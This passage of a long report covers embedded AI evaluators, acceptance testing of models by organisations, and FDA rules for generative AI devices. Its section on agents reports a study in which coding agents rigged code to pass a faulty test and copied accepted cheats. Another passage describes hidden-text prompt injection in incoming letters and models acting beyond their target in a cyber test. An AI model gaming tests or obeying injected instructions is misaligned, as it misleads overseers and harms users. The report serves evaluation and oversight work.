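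For that assessment, Anthropic could remove any non-public information. The terms it announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), are less restrictive. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's publications and can remove only information in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. The next report should therefore contain more of the evidence, unless Anthropic interprets "architecture" very broadly.

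OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators employee-level access in September. On 16 November the company announced pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but also concluded that their access was much more restricted than promised.

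Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant each request for more access. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is odd because internal use is a main reason for placing evaluators inside the company. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete findings.

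Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) called the right to explain the pilot's limits publicly an essential part of Apollo's agreement. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, Apollo had said by 4 December that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, possibly so much that Apollo couldn't tell whether the models can act against users.

| Assessment | People and time | Access | Limits on publication |
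|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March | One person for three weeks | Part of the system that monitors internal agents | METR's later risk report left out some context without marking each omission |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July and August | Six days on site, instead of the planned two | Transcripts and staff, but not the model involved or direct access to infrastructure data | OpenAI could remove any non-public information beyond the agreed account of scope and terms |
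| METR at Anthropic, October terms | Six people | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have | No veto; redactions only in fixed categories |
| Apollo at OpenAI, November terms | Six people for four months | Training, evaluations and internal use, within set limits | Apollo may publicly explain the limits on its work |
| Transluce at OpenAI, November terms | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected evaluations and transcripts | Nothing on internal-only models; OpenAI can request redactions |

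Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is paying the evaluators in the assessments whose finances are public. METR received free use of Anthropic's models for the eleven-week study, but no money. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, which covers computing costs and provides devices and desks.

### Four levels of assurance

Readers can't judge how far to trust an evaluation just from knowing that the evaluator was "embedded", or working inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The higher the level, the less auditors have to take on trust from the company.

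At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and mostly judge a particular system. A reader could conclude that competent outsiders had tested that system and found the company's claims consistent with the information they received, though the company might have withheld something important.

AAL-2 requires auditors to use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine more of the organisation. A reader of the audit could then have some confidence in how the company manages its risks, including those from models it hasn't released.

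At AAL-3, auditors would assume even less and examine systems and decisions across the company. They would probably find honest mistakes and careless omissions, but they might miss a determined deception. A reader would need an AAL-4 audit to conclude that the company had not deceived the auditors about anything important.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They don't think the two highest levels are feasible yet. In January they described AAL-1 as the best anyone was doing. METR's October terms offer the sort of access AAL-2 requires, but six people can't yet examine the whole company. Transluce's pilot looks closer to AAL-1, since OpenAI selects most of the material.

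Brundage and colleagues want these audits to cover a company's internal use of AI as well as misuse, theft of models or data, social harms such as addiction, and errors that hurt users. An auditor could in principle look for the kind of mistake that cost the homeowner $8,000. Brundage and colleagues also want every conclusion to expire when the conditions behind it change, so the conclusions of an audit of the September claims tool would have expired with the November update.

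### Bank examiners and financial auditors

Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest institutions. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency has a permanent presence at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. Banking shows that companies with valuable secrets can host outsiders for years. Bank inspectors in Europe work in locked offices with read-only access to the systems they need. In the United States, some senior examiners must wait a year after leaving before they can take a paid job at a bank they supervised. AI developers could copy both practices.

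The resemblance to bank examiners is weaker when it comes to power. A bank can't ask its examiners to leave, and their agency can order the bank to change. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger Gyges (2026) flatly says it isn't, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges is right about the authority, but the conclusion goes too far. METR has already disputed Anthropic's judgement on an important threshold, and the dispute is public. Nobody knows yet how Anthropic would react to a finding that threatened the release of a major model.

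Secrecy also limits METR much more than it limits bank examiners. American law keeps most of what examiners find confidential, but their agency can still act on it. METR can't order anyone to do anything, so its influence depends largely on what it can publish, and redactions weaken that influence.

Financial auditors also have the advantage of knowing what they are checking. Two accountants who apply the same rules to the same ledger should get similar figures. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is too early to talk about "verifying" or "auditing" the risk of losing control of AI, because companies don't make standard claims about it and nobody has settled methods for measuring it. METR's experience at Anthropic supports her view. Much of the evidence it saw there could plausibly be read in several ways, and researchers on both sides were unsure how to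 put it together, a problem that better access won't fix. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*.

Six evaluators is also a tiny team for a company whose agents work around the clock. The American nuclear regulator manages with as few as two resident inspectors at a plant, but those inspectors check a slow-changing facility against detailed written rules and can call on the whole agency for help. Evaluators inside an AI company have to work out what to measure while the systems they are testing change.

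### Keeping evaluators independent

Money is the most obvious reason an evaluator may go easy on a company, but evaluators may also have friends there, hope for a job there, or fear that a harsh report will end their access. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR.

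Each of these problems calls for a different remedy. Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period before evaluators can join a developer they have assessed or one of its competitors, which makes a future job offer less tempting. A waiting period doesn't prevent friendships with the company's staff. Rotating evaluators helps with that, but each new team has to learn the company's systems, and few people are qualified. A simpler alternative is to have off-site colleagues review the findings. Evaluators should also disclose their ties to the company, since excluding everyone with a connection to a frontier developer would leave hardly anyone to do the work.

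The fear of losing access is harder to remove while assessments are voluntary. Contracts can help by fixing evaluators' rights in advance and letting them report publicly what the company refused to show them, as Transluce plans to do. Brundage and colleagues also propose standard terms, so that a developer can't shop around for a friendly auditor, and a body that oversees auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. The model for this body is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after Enron collapsed. Enron's auditor had also earned large consulting fees from the company.

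Donations currently fund some evaluators, so developers don't have to pay them. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months this year. It isn't clear that donors could pay for permanent teams at every frontier company, or that they should, when the companies have far more money. If developers paid a levy and an independent body distributed it, the industry could fund evaluators without each company choosing its own. But someone would have to run the levy, and companies could easily leave a voluntary one.

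In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, and noted that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluators. This investment could supply many of the people the field lacks, which will matter when Illinois starts requiring annual audits in 2028. However, Accenture also earns revenue by helping businesses and governments deploy AI. Anthropic's own criteria for independence rule out evaluators who hold equity in the company they assess, but a consulting firm can meet that requirement and still have clients who are waiting for the company's next model.

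## How an organisation tests a model before relying on it

Even an evaluator working inside Anthropic or OpenAI can't tell an insurer whether a model will summarise the insurer's storm claims correctly, so the insurer has to test this itself. An organisation can check an AI system much as buyers check bridges and payroll software, with an acceptance test, which is a final check against agreed requirements before the buyer takes over the product.

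A hypothetical benefits office answers 10,000 letters a month and wants a model to draft the replies. Every figure about this office is invented. Its manager has to decide whether to use the model, under what conditions, and what would make her stop using it.

### Describing the job and its errors

"Drafting letters" is too vague to test. The manager needs to write down what the model receives (the incoming letter, the case record, the current rules), what it produces, who reads the draft before it is sent, and which letters it must never handle, such as appeals.

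Then she lists the ways a reply can go wrong and how much harm each would do. A misspelled street name calls for an apology, but a wrong deadline can make someone miss the chance to appeal. Wrongly telling someone that she doesn't qualify for a benefit may be worse, because many people will believe the letter and the office will never hear about the mistake.

False alarms also cost money. *Context-Aware Pre-Deployment Evaluation of AI Systems* (Uduimoh, Yusuf and Osho, 2026) cites an algorithm at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions that wrongly flagged more than 200,000 housing benefit claims as high risk over three years. The unnecessary checks cost about £4.4 million. A test that counted only missed fraud would have overstated how well the algorithm worked.

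The manager should also set the pass mark before she sees any results. Once a project has a budget and a launch date, people readily find reasons to accept a disappointing score.

### What public scores measure

The supplier will probably offer benchmark scores, some of which seem relevant. An office that sends out official letters would like to know how often a model makes things up, for example. One test of this is Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from an independent firm that compares models. It asks factual questions and allows the model to decline. The firm calls its measure the "hallucination rate":

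rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer, so the formula leaves out correct answers. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, answers 10 wrongly, and declines or only partly answers 30, its rate is 10 ÷ (10 + 30), or 25%, although it gave a wrong answer to only 10% of the questions.

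The rate varies widely among the leading models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports November rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports late-October rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

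It would be a mistake to pick the model with the lowest rate. The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, which makes it possible to work out roughly what each model did with 100 questions:

| Model and effort setting | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |
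| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |

Fable can answer most of the questions, but it guesses on more than half of those it can't. Per 100 questions, it gives 7 more wrong answers than Carbon and leaves 28 fewer for someone to look up. Carbon is therefore the better choice if a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as a missing one, and Fable is better if it does less than that. The benchmark doesn't measure how much harm either does. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) suggested in *AA-Omniscience* that models that know less but rarely guess may suit systems that can look things up elsewhere.

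Even with the right ratio, the manager would be comparing models on the wrong task. The questions test what a model remembers, but for benefit letters the office will give it a case record. A model that guesses about obscure facts may or may not copy a deadline correctly from a document. Leaked questions don't seem to be the problem, because scores on the public and private questions were almost identical across 86 models, with a correlation of 0.991.

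Results also depend on the model's settings. Artificial Analysis lists Carbon at 4% on medium effort and 11% on high. Two figures with the same name may also measure different things. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI changed the hallucination rate in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra from 4.2% to 2% on launch day. That same month, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 51% for the model.

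A high overall ranking isn't enough reason to rely on a model either. GPT-6.2 Astra came second in the firm's overall index, but Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that most of the user feedback was negative. He thinks the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants.

### A test set from the office's own files

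Uduimoh and colleagues built the kind of test a deployer needs. They wrote 150 text messages in the style of real Nigerian bank alerts and common local scams, and asked six models to label each one safe, suspicious or a scam. The models were older and smaller than today's best, but a Nigerian finance company could afford them.

With no special instructions, Mistral Small flagged 84.8% of the legitimate messages as suspicious or fraudulent, and GPT-4o mini flagged 81.8%. General safety instructions roughly halved those rates. Instructions that named Nigerian banks and explained local fraud helped some models a lot, but these two still flagged 48.5%, slightly more than with the general instructions. With the local instructions, Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest false alarm rate, 6.1%, but missed about a quarter of the scams. The standard safety benchmarks that Uduimoh and colleagues examined contain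 no Nigerian bank alerts, so they would not have revealed these problems.

The whole exercise cost less than $2.50 in model fees, but people's time was the larger expense. A specialist in Nigerian fraud reviewed every label, and the team made 24 corrections to its answer key. Many were to the labels of genuine bank messages that look odd to anyone who doesn't know the banks. An office that skips this review will wrongly pass some drafts and wrongly fail others.

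The benefits office has an advantage over these researchers because it has real letters. It should draw most of its test at random from the past year's letters, then add a separate batch of awkward cases: contradictory records, bad scans, people who ask three questions at once. It should score the two batches separately, because a combined error rate would describe neither ordinary work nor the hard cases. It should also withhold some cases from the supplier, who might otherwise tune the tool to them, even in good faith.

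Testing more letters gives a more precise estimate of the model's error rate. If the model gets 8 of 400 random letters wrong, its error rate in the sample is 2%. The 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 1% to 4%, so there could be 100 to 400 wrong drafts a month. Testing four times as many random letters would roughly halve the width of that interval. Random sampling won't find enough examples of rare but serious errors, such as a wrong refusal, so the organisation has to rely mostly on the awkward batch to find them.

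The same graders should mark a sample of letters that the staff wrote, without knowing whether the staff or the model wrote each letter. Few offices know their own error rate. Without it, the manager may reject a model that is better than her staff, or accept a worse one because 2% sounds small.

### Ten thousand letters

Suppose the model does get 2% of its drafts wrong, and a member of staff reviews each draft before it goes out. With *N* letters, an error rate *e*, a share *c* of errors that the reviewer catches, and *t* minutes per review:

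wrong letters sent = *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*)

hours of review = *N* × *t* ÷ 60

A careful review takes three minutes and catches 80% of the errors, while a quick one takes one minute and catches 40%. Writing a letter by hand takes ten minutes.

| | Three-minute review | One-minute review | Writing by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 200 | 200 | none, since staff write the letters |
| Wrong letters sent | 40 | 120 | depends on the staff |
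| Staff hours | 500 | 167 | 1,667 |

Both kinds of review save well over a thousand hours a month, so the tool will look like a success with either, but the office still has to choose between them. (Rewriting rejected drafts adds about 27 hours with the first kind and 13 with the second.) The longer review takes 333 more hours and stops 80 more wrong letters, which is a little over four hours of work for each additional letter stopped. That is far too long to spend on a misspelled street name, but well worth it to prevent a wrongly refused benefit. The office could therefore spend one minute reviewing each simple acknowledgement and three minutes, or ten, on any letter that affects a payment.

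The comparison with hand-written letters depends on the staff's own error rate, which isn't in the table. If the staff get 0.4% of their letters wrong, they send out 40 incorrect letters a month, the same as the model with careful review. If they get 1.2% wrong, the model is as accurate as they are even with a quick review.

All of this depends on the catch rate, which is the easiest figure to make up because a manager can't see the errors her reviewers missed, whereas she can measure the minutes from the computer logs.

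### How well people catch a model's mistakes

Experiments give reasons to doubt an optimistic figure. One is that people are more likely to miss things they rarely see. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images, much as baggage screeners look for weapons. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

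Reading a letter differs from searching a picture, but if something similar happens in the benefits office, a better model could bring little benefit. Suppose an update cuts the error rate from 2% to 0.5%, leaving 50 wrong drafts a month. If reviewers still caught 80% of them, only 10 would go out. If reviewers had got used to drafts being fine and caught only 30%, 35 would go out, compared with 40 before the update.

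People also defer to a machine's suggestion even when they have the skill to do better. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists a set of breast scans with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%. Experience helped, but a hospital that relied on its senior doctors to catch the errors would have missed more than half of them.

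A third experiment used a language model. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. They gave some of them a business problem that GPT-4 tended to get wrong, though a careful reader could solve it from the material provided. About 84% of the consultants without AI solved it. Those with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to solve it, and those who had also received a short training on using the model did worst. The training may have made them more confident in the model.

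The wider evidence is more mixed. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions, while tasks that involved creating content showed gains. Drafting a letter involves both. These studies used older AI systems, and a reviewer of today's models faces fewer and probably subtler errors. A reviewer could fairly doubt that this makes the job easier, and the rare-item results support that doubt.

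The office can measure its own catch rate by planting known errors in the drafts. Airport security services do this by inserting images of weapons into luggage scans. If reviewers catch 80 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 71% and 87%. Somebody has to remove any planted errors the reviewers miss before the letters are sent, and staff should know about the practice beforehand so that they don't feel tricked when they discover it.

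Changing the order of work may also help, for example by having a reviewer look up the deadline in the case record before she sees the one in the draft. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that designs of this kind, which make people think before accepting a suggestion, reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. People liked the most effective designs least, so a manager who chooses the review screen by staff survey may choose a less effective one.

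### Setting permissions

A drafting tool needs to read case records and save drafts, but it doesn't need to send letters, change bank details or browse the web. Each extra permission lets the same mistake do more damage. A model that misreads a record can produce a bad paragraph if it can only save drafts, but it could stop somebody's payment if it can also change bank details.

The office should enforce these limits through its ordinary access controls, not just through instructions to the model. In the British institute's July cyber test, two models went beyond their target and acted against outsiders. The effect of instructions varies widely between models. In the Nigerian test, Mistral Small replied with usable fraud material to 99.4% of prompts without general safety instructions and 3.1% with them. Qwen 2.5 7B did so for 86.3% of prompts with the same instructions, slightly more than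 without them.

Incoming letters are another risk, because anyone can write to a benefits office. Someone could include an instruction to the model, perhaps in tiny white type, to approve the claim or quote another person's record. Security specialists call this prompt injection. The manager can have a colleague write twenty such letters and see how the system handles them.

### Agents that learn from one another

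Once drafting is automated, the next proposal will be to automate the review, or to let several agents learn from a shared folder of approved letters. Testing each agent alone won't show the effects of either change. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, where each session in which a model submitted work counted as one agent. The agents worked on programming problems in which one of the visible tests had a wrong expected answer, so correct code always failed it. They had instructions not to get around the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish as specified. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it wrote code to produce the wrong answer that the test expected.

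Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams of 4 or 16 that shared a record of one another's work, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence telling the teams that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that were not given it. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

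Catching a cheat did not always stop later agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record cheated anyway. Adding a note that an audit had reversed an acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest agents worked much better if they came early. In one experiment with an unlabelled cheat in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But once a cheat had been labelled as accepted in the record, 82% cheated despite a warning.

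The habit of cheating carried over to new work in the same conversation. On a second problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of the others. Among fresh agents that took over with only written notes, 39% cheated, so starting new sessions often seems worthwhile. Vaid also planted single cheaters in networks of 256 agents, each able to see six neighbours' work. The share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But none of 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem in the same networks, so cheating doesn't always spread.

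Most of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so a buyer shouldn't choose a supplier on this result alone.

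Office work contains impossible checks too. Suppose the letter system rejects any draft without a case number, and some old records don't have one. An agent could report the problem or invent a number. If a letter with an invented number gets into the folder of approved letters, other agents might copy it. The manager can test for this by planting such a letter and watching the whole team of agents. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes checks that the agents can't see, but letting warnings reach the team before the work passes. Vaid didn't test whether removing rejected work from the shared record stops the spread, but this takes little effort to try.

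### Running beside the old process, then in stages

If the system passes on old cases, the office can run it for a month beside the existing process. Staff write and send letters as usual while the system drafts replies to the same post, and nobody sends the drafts. A colleague then compares a sample of both without knowing which are the system's. The office has to pay for both processes during the trial, but it can reveal problems that last year's files can't, such as a rule that changed in April or a scanner that cuts off the bottom line. It doesn't show how reviewers will behave once they start to rely on the drafts.

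That has to wait for live use, which can start with 500 simple letters a month, or 5% of the post. The manager needs a rule for when to pause. At a 2% error rate, she expects about 10 wrong drafts in 500. If she pauses whenever a month brings 16 or more, she will pause about one month in twenty even when the error rate is still 2%. If the rate doubles to 4%, the rule will make her pause in the first month about 84% of the time. The rule only works if someone checks those 500 drafts thoroughly, because a reviewer who catches only 80% of the errors will make the model look better than it is.

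If the results stay acceptable, she can extend the tool to a quarter of the letters and then to most of them, leaving the hardest kinds until last or excluding them. She also needs to be able to return to writing letters by hand, which takes about eleven full-time people for 10,000 letters. If the office reassigns all of them in the second month, it can't switch the tool off in the third, even if the stopping rule requires it.

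### When the supplier changes the model

The acceptance test applies only to the system as it was that week, and models change quickly. According to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), Gemini 4 Neon, released in November, was Google's fourth model in seven weeks. Newer models are usually better, but not at every job. In September, for example, GPT-6 Astra's guessing rate was 51%, down from its predecessor's 92%. But in November, GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol on a test of questions about software. Artificial Analysis found that the score fell because the newer model was more likely to leave out key facts, which is also how the storm claim went wrong.

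The office should rerun its test whenever the model, the filters, the effort setting or the standing instructions change, and compare the results letter by letter. Suppose the old version got 8 of 400 letters wrong and the new one gets 9. The totals are nearly the same, but if the two versions fail on different letters, reviewers who learned to check deadlines may now need to check amounts. The office can also run a small automatic test every night. Fifty letters are enough to detect a collapse in accuracy, but not a drift in the error rate from 2% to 4%.

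Many developers let customers stay on a fixed version for a while, which gives the office time to test the next one. The developer will eventually retire the old version, and the filters around the model can change even while the version stays the same. The office also has to keep its test up to date. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions from its test in October because models were answering nearly all of them correctly, which lowered most models' scores even though no model had got worse. If the office changes its test letters, it has to run the old and new models on both sets of letters before comparing the models.

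### Frameworks, standards and contracts

Managers can choose from several ready-made procedures, none of which sets a pass mark. The easiest to start with is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023), which is free and voluntary. It groups the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Describing the job is part of mapping, and the tests above are part of measuring, which NIST says should happen in conditions similar to real use. NIST deliberately doesn't prescribe how much risk to accept, so two offices could follow the framework equally well while one sends out 40 wrong letters a month and the other 400.

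ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023, covers who in an organisation is responsible for AI and how the organisation assesses risks and effects on people, deals with suppliers, and corrects problems. Unlike NIST's framework, it allows an outside body to certify that the organisation complies. The certificate is useful evidence that a supplier has working procedures, but it applies to the management system rather than the accuracy of any product. A certified supplier can still sell a tool that gets deadlines wrong, and a buyer in a hurry may mistake the certificate for evidence that the tool is accurate.

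Government buyers have firmer rules. In April 2025 the White House budget office told American federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, with tests that reflect the results expected in real use. An agency that can't inspect the model has to test it another way, such as by sending it questions and examining the answers. A companion memo on procurement covers how suppliers give notice before adding new AI features. Agencies can waive some of the requirements, and the memos don't set sample sizes or error rates. The memos bind only federal agencies, but a city or an insurer could copy the wording.

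Uduimoh and colleagues note that Nigeria's central bank has required financial institutions to adopt automated anti-money-laundering systems since March 2026, with yearly audits afterwards, but hasn't specified any test before purchase. They propose three levels of testing. The lowest requires accuracy on local cases, the next adds attempts to misuse the system under different instructions, and the highest adds instructions written for the local setting and a check by someone independent of both supplier and buyer. The benefits office could adopt this scheme now, but it would have to choose its own pass marks.

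The manager can use a contract to get what the frameworks leave out. She would want access to logs and the right to test the system and keep the results. She would also want notice before any change to the model, filters or instructions, and a period in which the old version stays available. TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs* recommends that contracts also state who bears the cost if a government review delays a model, as recently happened with GPT-5.6 for about two weeks. It also recommends listing which of an organisation's tools depend on which models. Few buyers could produce such a list today without asking their suppliers.

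Contracts also have gaps. A vendor can pass on only the notice it gets from the developer. Refunding the subscription fee does nothing for a person who missed her appeal. And a small office may not get these terms, since Imsirovic found that even insurers struggle to get them. Small buyers could do better by sharing test cases, as Uduimoh and colleagues suggest for African countries, and thirty offices with the same tool would spot a bad update much sooner than one. They would have to keep part of the shared set secret, or suppliers would soon be selling tools that do very well on the letters in the set but not necessarily on others.

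## How sector regulators fit general-purpose AI into existing rules

The manager of a benefits office can choose her own pass mark, but a company that sells insulin software or a bank that scores borrowers must satisfy a regulator. Most of these regulators require a company to state what its product is for (the intended use) and gather evidence that the product does that job safely. The regulator then approves the product, or lets the company go ahead and inspects it from time to time. If the company later changes the product, it may need new evidence and a new approval.

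This works well for a hip implant, but every step is harder with a general-purpose model. A model that can draft sermons and read blood tests has no single intended use. Gathering evidence about a model can take months, and the developer may have replaced it by then. The regulator can inspect the hospital or bank that uses the model but often has no authority over the company that trained it. That company decides when to change the model and may not know that a regulated product depends on it.

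### What counts as a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that helps clinicians make decisions. According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), software must meet four conditions to be exempt. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must display or analyse medical information, it must make its recommendations to a health professional, and it must let that professional check the basis for each recommendation so that she doesn't mainly rely on the software.

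Language models have the most trouble meeting the last condition, because the reasons a model gives for an answer may not be what produced it. A tool that quotes the clinical guideline behind its advice comes closer to meeting it. *FDA loosens the reins*, from the law firm McDermott, advises makers of such tools to consider whether clinicians can get enough access to the training data for a real review.

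In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its enforcement of the conditions without changing how it interprets the law. It still reads the law as calling for a list of options, but it won't enforce this against a tool that recommends a single drug when only one is clinically appropriate. The same leniency may cover software that drafts a radiologist's report, including a suggested diagnosis, from her written findings, but not software that works from the scan itself. The FDA still doubts that software for urgent decisions can qualify, because the clinician may not have time to check it. The new guidance doesn't mention AI or chatbots for patients.

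Because regulation depends largely on intended use, similar products can be regulated very differently. A start-up that sells a chatbot to advise people with chest pain would probably need FDA authorisation, but a general-purpose chatbot can give the same advice to far more people without authorisation because its developer doesn't sell it for that purpose. The trade publication MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots currently fall outside the FDA's remit. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told the publication that she considers them one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI in health.

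One argument for the boundary is that the FDA couldn't review every conversation about health, just as libraries don't need a licence to lend medical textbooks. But a chatbot, unlike a textbook, can ask follow-up questions and then tell a particular person to stay at home. The boundary also affects what companies build. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for example by sticking to administrative work, because "no one really wants to be the guinea pig".

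### Agreeing changes in advance

The FDA has authorised about 1,500 devices that contain some form of AI. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* reports that most of their makers only had to show that the device was "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. A later change that could significantly affect safety normally requires a new application.

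Since 2020, some makers have used a predetermined change control plan to avoid repeat applications. The maker lists the changes it expects to make and the tests each must pass. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the maker can then make those changes without asking again.

UpDoc, an app for adults with type 2 diabetes, has such a plan. A doctor enters the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient reports blood sugar readings by speaking or typing, and the app replies with instructions. According to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, a language model handles the conversation while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists the changes UpDoc can make, which include changing how many readings go into an average, adding newly approved insulins,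 translating the app into Spanish, and taking readings from another source such as a new glucose monitor. The software must pass every automated test after each change, imported readings must match typed ones exactly, and the same inputs must always produce the same dose.

The published list doesn't include replacing the language model. The FDA's summary doesn't mention a language model, and a spokesperson for the health department told MedTech Dive that the agency had not yet authorised any device with generative AI. But UpDoc advertises its app as the first cleared medical software with a language model that talks to patients. One possible explanation is that the FDA regards the dose calculator as the device and the conversation as only a way to enter data.

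UpDoc's design limits the damage a new language model could do, because the model cannot alter the dosing formula. But if a new model records a patient's "one hundred and eighty" as "one hundred and eighteen", the formula will calculate the dose from the wrong reading.

Change plans suit products whose makers can say in advance what will change. Nobody can list what the next version of a general-purpose model will do differently, so a plan for replacing the current version could specify only the tests the new one has to pass, and its value would depend on how good those tests are.

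### Examining software like a doctor

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. On its page for the paper, the agency stresses that the paper isn't guidance, or even draft guidance, and takes no position on whether its ideas would need new legal powers. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could take months or years.

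The FDA would place each function of a device on a grid according to how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, relays the agency's examples. Advice on a cream for poison ivy ranks low, while advice on whether chest pain needs a hospital ranks high, although both are only information. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower a tool's rank. A tool that sent everyone to the emergency department would also fail, because needless visits do harm.

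Nobody can test every question a patient might ask, so the FDA is considering an approach based on how doctors qualify. The first stage, like an exam, would test a device's medical knowledge, whether it recognises emergencies, and whether it answers consistently when a patient rephrases a question or speaks a dialect. The second stage would resemble supervised practice. In the lighter tests, the maker would run the device on old cases, or alongside real care with its answers hidden. The more demanding tests would involve actors playing patients, clinicians judging the device's work on real cases, and a study that follows patients over time. The FDA would test the finished device, not just the model inside it.

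In its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objected to the idea of general "competency". It wants the FDA to test specific tasks instead, such as taking a history or recognising when to refer the patient. The Chamber has a point, because a model can do very well on one task and badly on another that a doctor would find easier. But patients will also ask about things that aren't on the list of tested tasks. The device at least has to detect when a question falls outside its job, which is one of the abilities the FDA proposes to test.

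Lenz (2026) points out a more basic problem in *Regulating a Moving Target*, which is that the FDA doesn't discuss how to write design requirements for software whose answers vary and whose model keeps changing. A maker should derive its pass marks from these requirements.

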